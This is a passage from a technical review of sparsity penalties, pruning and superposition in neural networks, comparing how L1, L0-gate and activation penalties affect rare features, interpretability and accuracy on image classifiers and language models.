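At k = 500, only 1.2% and 4.8% of the units had been dead. Another 100 passes through the data with k at 50 revived no units on the grey shapes and about 3% of all units on the coloured scenes, even though training included steps to revive inactive units. L1 and top-k were closer in sparsity than Roy and colleagues suggest. They attribute the worse result for L1 to its greater sparsity, which they put at over 99% against 90% for top-k, but keeping 50 of 8,192 units active leaves 99.4% off. The 90% seems to refer to the drop in k from 500 to 50. Both the images and the model were very simple, so the exact rates are weak evidence about larger networks.

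### A rare feature under each penalty

A feature is a property of the input that a network can represent, such as a curve or a dog's ear. Suppose one feature is present on 1% of inputs, and detecting it lowers the training loss by 0.5 on those inputs, or 0.005 on average over all inputs. A fixed penalty of 0.01 for an open gate exceeds this benefit, so the gate closes. An activation penalty of 0.1 per use averages only 0.001, so the channel stays. The second row of the table shows the reverse case, a common feature of little use.

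| Present on | Benefit when present | Average benefit | Gate cost of 0.01 | Charge of 0.1 per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.5 | 0.005 | closes | costs 0.001, stays on |
| 60% of inputs | 0.05 | 0.03 | stays open | costs 0.06, turns off |

If p is how often the feature occurs and v is its benefit when present, the gate stays open when pv is greater than the fixed penalty. The activation penalty is also multiplied by p, so p cancels and only v matters. So gate penalties tend to remove rare features first, and activation penalties remove features that help little each time they are used. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mentions language models' knowledge of minor public figures, who probably account for fewer than one in a million word fragments. With a gate penalty of 0.01, a channel for one such person would have to lower the loss by more than 10,000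 each time that person appeared.

The L1 penalty on batch normalisation's γ falls between the two. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which is small for a rarely active channel, so a small γ is enough to give the channel a strong signal. If a feature raises a channel from 0 to 1 on 1% of inputs, a γ of about 0.1 keeps that step at full size, compared with 0.49 for a feature active on 60% of inputs. When a feature is active on a small fraction p of inputs, the penalty grows roughly with the square root of p while the benefit grows with p, so rare features are still at a disadvantage, though a smaller one.

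### Why sparsity could make channels easier to read

The main argument that sparsity helps interpretability starts from the fact that many networks would compute exactly the same function if a layer's activations were rotated and the next layer's weights undid the rotation. Suppose a layer represents two features with two channels, one for each. After a 45-degree rotation, each channel responds to both features, so neither channel has a clear meaning on its own.

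| Features present | One channel each | Sum of absolute values | Rotated by 45° | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| second | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| both | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to explain polysemantic neurons. It cites Dreyer and colleagues, who found that one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 responded to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall birds and combination locks.

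The training loss is the same for every rotation, and so is a squared penalty, since a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. An L1 penalty does change. When one feature is present, the penalty is 1 for the separate code and 1.41 for the rotated code, so it favours giving each feature its own channel. The network can still reorder the channels or flip their signs without changing the penalty, but neither mixes features.

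The argument can fail when both features are present, because the rotated code then has the lower penalty, as the last row shows. The separate code has the lower average penalty only if the two features occur together on less than about 41% of the inputs that contain either. Two features that nearly always appear together would end up on one channel, and the other channel would carry the difference between them.

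A second limit is that the rotation leaves the network's computation unchanged only where no activation function acts on the individual channels, as in the vector that runs through a transformer. A ReLU treats each channel separately, so rotating its inputs changes what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a "privileged basis", meaning that its axes differ from other directions and its structure encourages features to line up with them. Convolutional channels and MLP neurons have this property without any penalty, so sparsity has less to fix there. Rotation also doesn't fully explain the neurons that Dreyer and colleagues studied in ResNet50, because those neurons come after a ReLU.

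### Why fewer channels could force features to share

The opposing argument is that a network may need more features than it has channels. Elhage and colleagues studied this with a toy model that has to squeeze n features through m channels, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the model stores feature i. Training minimises

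L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and examples, where Iᵢ is the feature's importance. Here "sparsity" means S, the rarity of features in the data. It is not a penalty, and raising it has the opposite effect to penalising activations.

The simplest case has two features and one channel. The model can use the channel for one feature and ignore the other, with W = (1, 0), or store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). In the second case, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). These are correct when only one feature is present. If the first is present at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If the second is present at 0.6, then h = −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. But if both are present at those values, then h = 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

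Sharing therefore fails only when both features are active at the same time. The table gives the average loss for two independent features of importance 1. In the middle column, the model uses its bias to output the average value of the feature it does not represent.

| Each feature is present on | One feature gets the channel | Both share it |
|---|---|---|
| all inputs | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
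| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

This kind of sharing, called superposition, works better once each feature is present on less than about 57% of inputs. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, trained models switched abruptly between not representing a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own direction.

For larger models they describe a balance between two terms. Without the final ReLU, the loss behaves like

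Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the model represents more features at full length. The second, called interference, rises when two features' directions overlap. With the ReLU, if only feature i is present and its value is 1, the interference on feature j becomes ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap then adds no interference, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap.

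With five features and two channels, the model stored only the two most important features when features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbours have an overlap of 0.31, which a bias of −0.31 cancels. All other pairs have an overlap of −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero.

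These first models have no activation function on their channels. Elhage and colleagues then added one in a model with ten features and five ReLU neurons. Every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was present at least half the time. When features were present 5 to 8% of the time, the model stored eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. A ReLU makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but superposition can prevent this.

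In another experiment, the network had to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were moderately rare, many neurons combined one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mix of features. This could mislead network dissection, which uses only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far any of these results apply to real networks.

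The toy model, applied to pruning, supports Frankle and Bau's Hypothesis C, that a smaller network has to compress its concepts. If two features each have a channel and pruning removes one of the channels, the network has to lose a feature or make both share the remaining channel. But pruning may not increase sharing when features greatly outnumber channels. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the channels in that case doubles the number of stored features, so halving the channels would halve the number of features and leave the amount of sharing about the same. Pruning may remove rarer features first, since frequent features tended to be better represented in the 1,000-feature toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025).

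### What a penalty changes about sharing

Another difference between the two kinds of penalty is that a gate penalty encourages features to share a channel, while an activation penalty is neutral. Suppose two features are each present on 1% of inputs and never together. With a gate penalty of 0.01 per channel, the total is 0.01 if they share a channel and 0.02 if each has its own. With an activation penalty of 0.1 per use, the average is 0.002 per input either way. Elhage and colleagues similarly point out that if only active neurons required computation, a network could split a polysemantic neuron into one for each feature without extra computation.

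"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports that adding λ Σ|h| to the loss removes superposition from its toy models but raises the training loss. The penalty removes features whose importance is below a threshold, especially those not aligned with a channel. Alignment matters because, as in the rotation example, a feature spread evenly over two channels incurs 1.41 times the penalty of one stored in a single channel. According to the paper, removing superposition from a real model with a fixed number of neurons would probably reduce its performance a lot.

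A tight limit on activations can still make features share a unit when they often occur together. For example, an autoencoder might have two units, only one of which can be active at a time, to represent two concepts, "dog" and "leash". Dogs appear alone in 10% of images, leashes alone in 1%, and both together in 5%. The reconstruction error for an image is the number of concepts the autoencoder misses or wrongly adds. If each concept has its own unit, the autoencoder misses one whenever both appear, so the average error is 0.05. If the leash unit instead stands for "dog and leash", errors occur only when a leash appears alone, and the average falls to 0.01.

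Mencattini and colleagues prove a general version of this under simplifying assumptions, such as concepts stored in perpendicular directions. If the best autoencoder for a given number of active units mixes concepts, one that keeps them separate must use more active units or reconstruct less accurately. They also trained a small autoencoder with three units, two active at a time, on four concepts that were each present with probability 0.2. Its units were nearly pure at first and became mixed as its reconstruction improved.

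Sharing can also arise by accident. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies the incentive to share in a one-layer model, but also notes that superposition is only one cause of polysemanticity. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random initial weights may assign two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. Regularisation is one of the causes the paper identifies. This fits the calculations above, because an L1 penalty pushes each feature towards a single channel but adds no extra penalty if another feature already uses that channel. If the two features never occur together, the training loss does not push them apart either.

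### Predictions for the three kinds of sparsity

The rotation argument predicts that channel sparsity will improve interpretability little. Suppose a layer with four channels represents two features, and a gate penalty closes two channels. The remaining two can still represent the features at any rotation. If the features are independent and vary equally, rotating them doesn't change the variance of each channel, so a penalty on γ is the same for every rotation. Closing redundant channels should therefore make the others no easier or harder to interpret. Once the penalty starts to close useful channels, the superposition argument predicts that features, especially rare ones, will disappear or share channels.

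Activation sparsity should help most in layers without an activation function and when features seldom occur together. Both arguments suggest that a moderate penalty is better than an extreme one. As the penalty increases, features that often occur together start to merge, and dead channels leave fewer channels for the other features.

Weight sparsity also removes the freedom to rotate the code. If two inputs each carry one feature, the separate code, with one feature per channel, needs two nonzero weights. The rotated code, with both features spread over both channels, needs four, so a penalty on weights favours the separate one. This makes a channel easier to understand only if its inputs already have clear meanings. The penalty does not prevent features from sharing a channel, though, because storing two features in opposite directions on one channel also takes just two weights. Weight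 sparsity should therefore spread each feature over fewer channels, but still leave some channels with more than one feature.

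## Accuracy lost as channels are removed

A network should stay as accurate as before if a penalty closes only redundant channels, and should lose accuracy once the penalty reaches channels that the task needs. Engineers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, usually with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the percentage of test images labeled correctly, and computation is the number of multiplications and additions per image. Most of the experiments below concern channel sparsity, but the largest comparison of penalties is based on removing individual weights.

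### Network Slimming

In 2017 Liu and colleagues tested Network Slimming on three kinds of network. The table shows the heaviest single-round pruning they report for each network on CIFAR and the network's accuracy after finetuning. It also includes their one ImageNet result.

| Dataset | Network | Channels removed | Computation removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
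| CIFAR-10 | VGGNet | 70% | 51.0% | 93.66% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 70% | 55.0% | 93.89% | 94.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 60% | 44.9% | 94.58% | 94.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGGNet | 50% | 37.1% | 73.26% | 73.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 60% | 47.1% | 74.64% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 60% | 50.6% | 76.63% | 76.09% |
| ImageNet | VGG-A | 50% | 30.4% | 63.31% | 63.34% |

Accuracy rose slightly in five of the seven rows. The largest gain came from lighter pruning, with DenseNet-40 reaching 94.81% on CIFAR-10 after losing 40% of its channels. Liu and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages the network from fitting noise in the training data. Some of the smaller gains may be luck. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained a similar VGG network five times on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.16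 points, more than the 0.14-point gain in the first row.

The ImageNet row is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the deleted channels were neurons in the fully connected layers, which lost 5,094 of 8,192, while the convolutional layers lost 378 of 2,752 channels, or 14%. The accuracy also depended on how well the original network had been trained. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained an 11-layer VGG network to 70.84%, and accuracy fell to 68.62% after they removed half its channels and finetuned it. The 2017 network started from only 63.31%, so finetuning may have had more room to recover the lost accuracy.

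On an ordinary graphics card, the pruned VGGNet in the first row processed a batch of 64 images in 0.005 seconds instead of 0.009. Its memory use fell less, from 697 to 499 megabytes, because most of the deleted channels were in deep layers, where feature maps are small.

### L0 gates

Louizos and colleagues tested hard-concrete gates on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR. Their small digit classifier, described earlier, was 98.6% accurate with one λ for all layers. Using a separate λ for each layer left far fewer neurons, and accuracy was 98.2%. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, kept 9 of its 20 feature maps in the first layer and 18 of 50 in the second. Its fully connected part kept 65 of 800 inputs and 25 of 500 hidden neurons, and the network was 99.0% accurate.

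On CIFAR they used a wide residual network. The natural comparison is with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random activations during training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dropout nor gates | 96.00% | 78.82% |
| Dropout | 96.11% | 81.15% |
| L0 gates | 96.17% | 81.25% |
| L0 gates, λ doubled | 96.07% | 80.96% |

Adding gates raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.4 points over the plain network, but dropout gave almost the same gain without removing any channels. The benefit probably came from the randomness of the gates.

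It is also unclear how many channels the finished networks had lost. Louizos and colleagues report the expected computation during training, when gates open and close at random. A gate that is open in 90% of training draws lowers this figure, but its fixed value after training is about 0.67, so its channel stays. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker applied gates to the individual weights of a wide residual network, which was sparse during training but had no zeros afterwards. When they got zeros in the finished network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped significantly.

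### The flat stretch and the fall

Liu and colleagues repeated the cycle of training with the penalty, pruning and finetuning six times on VGGNet to see where accuracy begins to fall. In each round, they removed channels with scaling factors below the median, up to half the channels in any layer.

| Round | Weights removed, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Weights removed, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
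| start | 0 | 93.66% | 0 | 73.26% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 93.49% | 59.1% | 73.48% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 93.89% | 79.2% | 73.48% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 93.90% | 89.8% | 70.92% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 93.41% | 95.3% | 69.41% |
| 5 | 98.3% | 92.27% | 98.3% | 63.65% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 90.30% | 99.4% | 53.27% |

Accuracy stays level for several rounds of removal and then drops. Suppose a layer has twelve channels: four that contribute nothing, two pairs of duplicates, and four that each carry a unique signal. Removing the four useless channels doesn't affect accuracy. Neither does removing one channel from each pair, provided the remaining channel compensates for the loss. Half the layer is then gone, and accuracy drops after that because every further deletion removes a signal that no other channel carries.

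The fall in accuracy looks steep partly because the table measures pruning as a share of the original weights. The last round on CIFAR-100 removed only 1.1% of the original weights, but that was almost two thirds of those remaining. Each round removed between about half and two thirds of the remaining weights, yet the accuracy loss still grew, from nothing in the second round to 2.6 points in the third and 10.4 in the sixth.

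### Plain L1 against polarisation

In 2020 Zhuang and colleagues compared their polarisation regulariser, which pushes gates towards either zero or an upper bound, with their own runs of Network Slimming. At the heavier pruning levels they added a control, a network with the same proportion of channels missing from every layer. All the methods trained for the same number of epochs.

| Dataset and network | Computation removed | Unpruned | L1 | Polarisation | Uniformly narrower |
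|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 47–48% | 93.80% | 93.27% | 93.83% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 68–71% | 93.80% | 91.20% | 92.63% | 92.25% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 53–54% | 76.15% | 74.88% | 75.63% | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70% | 76.15% | 70.61% | 74.15% | 73.78% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet v2 | 56–61% | 72.0% | 65.65% | 67.49% | 63.71% |

Polarisation did better than L1 in every row, and its advantage on ResNet-50 grew from 0.75 to 3.54 points as pruning became heavier. This fits the criticism that L1 weakens the channels it keeps. In one layer of ResNet-50, L1 produced a single cluster of scaling factors near 0.09, while polarisation produced one cluster at zero and another well above it.

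Both penalties look weaker in the last column. With 70% of the computation removed from ResNet-50, plain L1 did 3.17 points worse than making every layer narrower, and polarisation did only 0.37 points better. On MobileNet v2, both penalties did better than the narrower network, although the narrower network had lost slightly more computation.

### What moves the bend

A larger λ moves more channels close to zero before pruning, so more of them can be removed before accuracy drops. Without a penalty, the scaling factors of VGGNet were spread fairly evenly, so any threshold would have cut off channels that were still in use. At λ = 0.0001, nearly all of them lay close to zero. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which channel pruning on a normally trained ResNet could remove only about 10% of the weights before accuracy suffered. But a larger λ also weakens useful channels. In tests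 by Zhuang and colleagues, raising the λ of their penalty steadily increased both the computation saved and the accuracy lost.

The threshold determines how many channels are removed, and using a single threshold for the whole network can do disproportionate harm. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes deleted an entire layer of a digit classifier with two hidden layers. When they instead removed 80% of the neurons in each hidden layer, accuracy fell from 98.57% to 98.51%. A threshold in the gap between two clusters of gates is safer than one set by a percentage, because small errors in its position have little effect on which channels are removed.

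Finetuning allows more channels to be removed before accuracy falls. In the twelve-channel example, accuracy would start to fall after four deletions without finetuning and after six with it. On CIFAR-10, the finetuned DenseNet-40 fell behind the original network only when more than 80% of its channels had been removed. Further training can raise accuracy again. In the table of repeated pruning, VGGNet was 93.41% accurate on CIFAR-10 after the fourth round, and the penalised training run at the start of the fifth round raised the same narrow network to 94.04%. At the next smaller size, another run gave no improvement.

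Finetuning has less accuracy to recover if the network has already adapted to losing the channels. In *Structural Alignment for Network Pruning through Partial Regularization*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues use a small auxiliary network to choose which channels to delete within a computation budget, and apply group lasso only to those channels. The choice can change during training. They apply the penalty only after the first 20% of training, because it is hard to tell which channels a network will need when it has barely started to learn.

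A harder task uses more of the network, so accuracy starts to fall after fewer channels are removed. VGGNet began to lose accuracy in the third round of pruning on CIFAR-100 and in the fourth on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also falls sooner in networks with a leaner design. With polarisation, MobileNet v2, a network built for phones, lost 0.2 points when 28% of its computation was removed and 4.5 points when 57% was removed. ResNet-50 lost only 0.5 points on the same images when 54% was removed.

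### Whether simple magnitude pruning does as well

All these penalties complicate training, so in 2019 Gale and colleagues tested whether they were worth using, running more than 4,000 experiments on two large networks. They compared L0 gates, variational dropout and magnitude pruning. Variational dropout learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate and deletes the weights that tolerate the most. Magnitude pruning gradually deletes the smallest weights during training. All three methods removed individual weights rather than whole channels.

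The L0 gates failed on ImageNet. Across hundreds of runs, ResNet-50 either kept its full accuracy and lost no weights, or became sparse and did about as well as random guessing. Magnitude pruning worked with only modest tuning. Gale and colleagues left the first layer unpruned, removed no more than 80% of the last layer, and trained for 1.5 times as long. With 80% of its weights removed, the network was 76.52% accurate, compared with 76.69% before pruning. Hoefler and colleagues report 75.2% accuracy with 90% removed. Variational dropout was better only at the highest levels of sparsity, where it kept accuracy above 70% with less than 4% of the weights.

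In their reply, Gallego-Posada and colleagues report that two simple changes to the original L0 code let them train ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to preset levels of sparsity with competitive accuracy. Their gates switch off whole feature maps. This result counters the claim that L0 gates cannot work on such networks. There is still a case for the simpler method, which needs no gates.

Gale and colleagues expect the results for single weights to be an upper limit on what channel pruning can achieve, since a method that can delete any weight has more options. In a test on channels, Liu and colleagues compared their L1 penalty with an older method that deletes the filters with the smallest weights. On CIFAR-10, with 88.5% of VGGNet's weights removed, the penalised network was 93.80% accurate and the other was 93.12% accurate. On CIFAR-100, with about 75% removed, the accuracies were 73.48% and 71.64%.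 The older method removed fixed proportions of the filters in each layer, so part of the difference may come from where the channels were removed.

### Translation and language models

The second network that Gale and colleagues tested was a transformer that translates English into German, and L0 gates worked on it. The gates and variational dropout gave the best translations at low and middle levels of sparsity. Magnitude pruning gave the best translations at high levels, and it trained 1.24 times as fast as the gates and 1.65 times as fast as variational dropout. It remains unclear why the gates failed on ResNet-50 but worked on the transformer.

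Activation penalties save computation in another way, because a layer can skip the neurons that are inactive on the current word fragment. The saving is smaller than the number of inactive neurons suggests. Many language models use a gated MLP, which has three weight matrices of equal size. One of them determines which neurons are active, so the layer has to compute it in full. If it skips all other work for inactive neurons, a layer with 29 of its 5,632 neurons active, as in the penalised model of Cetin and colleagues, needs

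⅓ + ⅔ × 29/5,632 ≈ 34%

of the usual multiplications. With the 911 active neurons of the model trained without the penalty, it would need 44%. By this count, most of the possible saving is there before any penalty, for a layer whose activation function already produces exact zeros. Actual speed also depends on hardware, which handles full matrices more efficiently than scattered zeros.

### Training the small network from scratch

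Liu, Sun and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They built a small network with the layer widths that pruning had produced, gave it new random weights and trained it normally. If pruning works by finding valuable channels, this network should do worse than the finetuned one. In one version, they trained it for as many epochs as the large network, and in another they trained it for longer, to use about as much total computation. The table shows some of their results for widths found by Network Slimming.

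| Dataset and network | Channels removed | Unpruned | Finetuned | From scratch, same epochs | From scratch, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 70% | 93.53% | 93.60% | 93.30% | 93.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 60% | 95.04% | 94.23% | 94.58% | 94.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 60% | 76.80% | 74.17% | 75.05% | 75.73% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 40% | 73.82% | 73.35% | 73.24% | 73.19% |
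| ImageNet, VGG-11 | 50% | 70.84% | 68.62% | 70.00% | 71.18% |

With equal computation, training from scratch beat finetuning in eight of the ten CIFAR experiments and on ImageNet. Liu, Sun and colleagues conclude that pruning is useful for finding the width of each layer, and that the weights it preserves are not especially valuable. On VGG, networks with the widths found by Network Slimming needed only a fifth as many weights as uniformly narrowed networks to reach the same accuracy, but on ResNets and DenseNets these widths were sometimes no better than uniform narrowing.

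This suggests that the channels a penalty keeps are not uniquely suited to the task, since another set learned from a different random start can perform as well. Researchers who find channels that are easier to interpret in a pruned network should therefore compare that network with one of the same widths trained from scratch. Without this comparison, they cannot tell whether the penalty or the smaller size made the channels easier to interpret.

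Some replies narrow the claim. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) limits it to filter pruning with preset proportions for each layer, and to the question of whether inherited weights are useful. The original experiments had already found the opposite for single weights. When Liu, Sun and colleagues removed 60% of the convolutional weights of ResNet-50, finetuning gave 76.09% accuracy on ImageNet and the longer training from scratch gave 74.91%. Gale and colleagues found the same on both of their large networks, with a gap that widened as sparsity increased. Doubling the training time reduced the gap but did not close it, and neither did restoring the large network's exact initial random weights. Gale and colleagues stress that their finding covers only single weights and that the earlier evidence on channels is strong.

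Other replies dispute the claim itself. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods, including its own, beat retraining from random weights. These methods let the weights and the choice of what to remove adapt to each other during training. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) tested finetuning against retraining from random weights, and finetuning was generally more accurate, by a large margin on ImageNet.

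Differences in training time probably explain part of the disagreement. In six of the ten CIFAR experiments by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the small networks were less accurate than the finetuned ones when they trained for the same number of epochs, and more training reversed four of those results. Someone who already has a trained large network can save that time by pruning it. But the comparison by Zhuang and colleagues supports the sceptics on heavy pruning, where plain L1 can do worse than a narrow network that never had the extra channels.

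### What average accuracy can hide

A small average loss can be a large loss for a few classes. The polarised ResNet-50 lost 0.52 points on ImageNet. The test set used for such comparisons has 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so this is a net loss of 260 correct answers. If the loss were spread evenly, each class would lose about a quarter of a correct answer. The same figure would result if seven classes fell from average accuracy to almost zero and the other 993 did not change, or if the network got 1,260 images wrong that it used to get right and 1,000 right that it used to get wrong.

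Accuracy may fall more for some classes than others, because gate penalties tend to remove rarely used features first. Suppose a channel helps with only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and without it the network can only guess at images of that class. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so a guess among 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. The channel can lower the loss by at most 6.9 on one image in a thousand, or 0.0069 on average. If the penalty for an open gate is 0.01, the gate closes, and average accuracy falls by no more than 0.1 percentage points even if the network misclassifies every image of that class. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, a channel that serves one class can lower the average loss by up to ln 10 divided by 10, or 0.23, so the same gate would stay open.

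## Which channels and attention heads are switched off

If penalties tend to remove rarely used features, the finished network should lack those features. Several groups have checked which filters or attention heads were removed and what the remaining ones do. Their evidence concerns channel sparsity, although some groups removed the filters or heads by means other than a gate penalty.

### Filters that switch off without a sparsity penalty

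Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that many filters switch off under ordinary L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of a network's parameters. They trained a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters, using batch normalisation and ReLU. They counted a filter as inactive if the absolute value of its scaling factor γ was below 0.001 after training, and setting these filters to zero did not change the test error. The table gives the most accurate run for each combination. SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches of images, and Adam is an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient.

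| Training | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Test error | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, L2 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, weight decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam, neither | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| SGD, L2 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 37.4% |

SGD can switch filters off too, but only when the regularisation is strong enough to harm accuracy. In one such run on CIFAR-10, 27% of the filters were inactive and the error was 21.8%.

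Mehta and colleagues attribute this to how often a filter receives a gradient from the training loss. A filter's normalised value x̂ passes the ReLU only when γx̂ + β is positive, which for a positive γ means x̂ > −β/γ. With γ = 1 and β = −2, only values more than two standard deviations above the average pass. For all other values, the filter receives no gradient from the training loss, but the regulariser still shrinks γ at every step. A filter that is active on few images therefore switches off if this shrinkage outweighs the occasional updates from the training loss.

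A squared penalty pulls γ toward zero less strongly as γ shrinks, but training runs long enough for γ to become tiny anyway. Suppose γ starts at 1, the L2 constant is 0.0001, and the training loss contributes no gradient. With the SGD settings in these experiments, γ shrinks by about 0.01% per step and falls below 0.001 after about 69,000 of the more than 300,000 steps. With Adam, this takes roughly 1,000 steps, because Adam divides the tiny L2 gradient by its own recent size, which turns it into a full step of about 0.001. Weight decay, in the sense used in the table, avoids this division by shrinking γ directly after Adam's update, which is consistent with the lower numbers in the second row. Adam still switched off more filters than SGD under weight decay. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to Adam learning filters that are active on fewer images, but they don't establish why it does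 so.

### Rarely active filters

Here, a filter's selectivity is the percentage of training images on which its largest activation anywhere in the image is at most 0.001 times its largest activation on any image. A filter that exceeds this threshold on 30 images out of 1,000 has a selectivity of 97%.

With weak regularisation on CIFAR-100, filters in the sixth layer were more selective under Adam than under SGD. With stronger L2, Adam switched off 64% of the filters in that layer, while the selectivity of the SGD filters hardly changed.

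Batch size provides another test. Larger batches should protect selective filters, since a filter active on 1% of images gets a gradient from about 33% of batches of 40 images and about 80% of batches of 160. On CIFAR-100, with the same number of training steps, the larger batches reduced the share of inactive filters from about 47% to 29%. A variant of ReLU that lets a small gradient through for negative inputs reduced it only to 41%, which suggests that most of these filters did not become inactive by accident.

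The share of filters that become inactive depends on how much spare capacity the network has. When every layer but the first had half as many filters, only 10% were inactive on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at most 0.2% of the full network's filters were inactive, compared with 7% (292 of 4,224) in VGG-16, a larger network.

If this account is right, regularisation can delete filters that detect something a person could name. A filter that responds only to the yellow patches of a fire salamander would be active on very few images, so the training loss would do little to counteract the regularisation. Mehta and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that removing class-specific units barely affects overall accuracy but can greatly reduce accuracy on the class concerned.

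But their measure describes how often a filter is active, not what activates it. A filter active on 3% of images may respond to an arbitrary mixture of things. Conversely, a filter that responds strongly to dogs and very faintly to everything else counts as unselective, because any activation above a thousandth of the maximum passes the threshold. In a follow-up, *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2019), they add that filters active on nearly every image may be just as dispensable. Methods that remove one filter at a time would miss these, because removing one makes accuracy drop sharply until finetuning restores it.

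### Colour filters and shape filters

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, looked at the images that activate each filter in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, which they pruned without a penalty. Their method, set out in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2017), temporarily deletes each filter in a layer in turn, measures the accuracy lost, permanently removes the filter whose deletion lost the least, and repeats. If two filters are duplicates, deleting the first reduces accuracy only a little, but deleting the second as well reduces it more, so the method should keep one of each pair.

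They stopped deleting filters when accuracy had fallen from 57% to 54%. By then, 102 of the 256 filters in the second layer were gone. For each filter, they found the nine image patches, out of a million, that activated it most, and they grouped similar-looking filters by eye. At least one filter tended to survive in each group, which they take as a sign that the deleted filters were redundant.

Random deletion would usually have produced the same result, because with 40% of the filters gone, a group of eight would lose every member less than 0.1% of the time, and a group of three about 6% of the time. The journal version, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2021), gives more informative counts. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each group by the share of filters removed from its layer.

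| Layer | Filters respond to | In the group | Removed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | diagonals | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | opposite diagonals | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | curves | 9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | diagonals | 7 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | dog heads | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | blobs | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |

Diagonal and curve filters in the second layer survived much more often than expected by chance. This supports the claim that the network depends on them, although Abbasi-Asl and Yu singled out these groups after seeing the results. They also conclude that some of the dog-head and blob filters are redundant, but those groups lost filters at about the average rate for their layer.

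Colour filters made up 14 of the first 20 filters removed from the second layer. For the first layer, the count was 17 in the 2017 papers and 15 in the 2021 version. The significance of these counts depends on how common colour filters were before any were removed. If half of the first layer's 96 filters responded to colour, removing 20 at random would take out about ten colour filters. The filters that mattered most covered a wide range of orientations and levels of detail, and Abbasi-Asl and Yu conclude that shape is often more important than colour for recognising objects.

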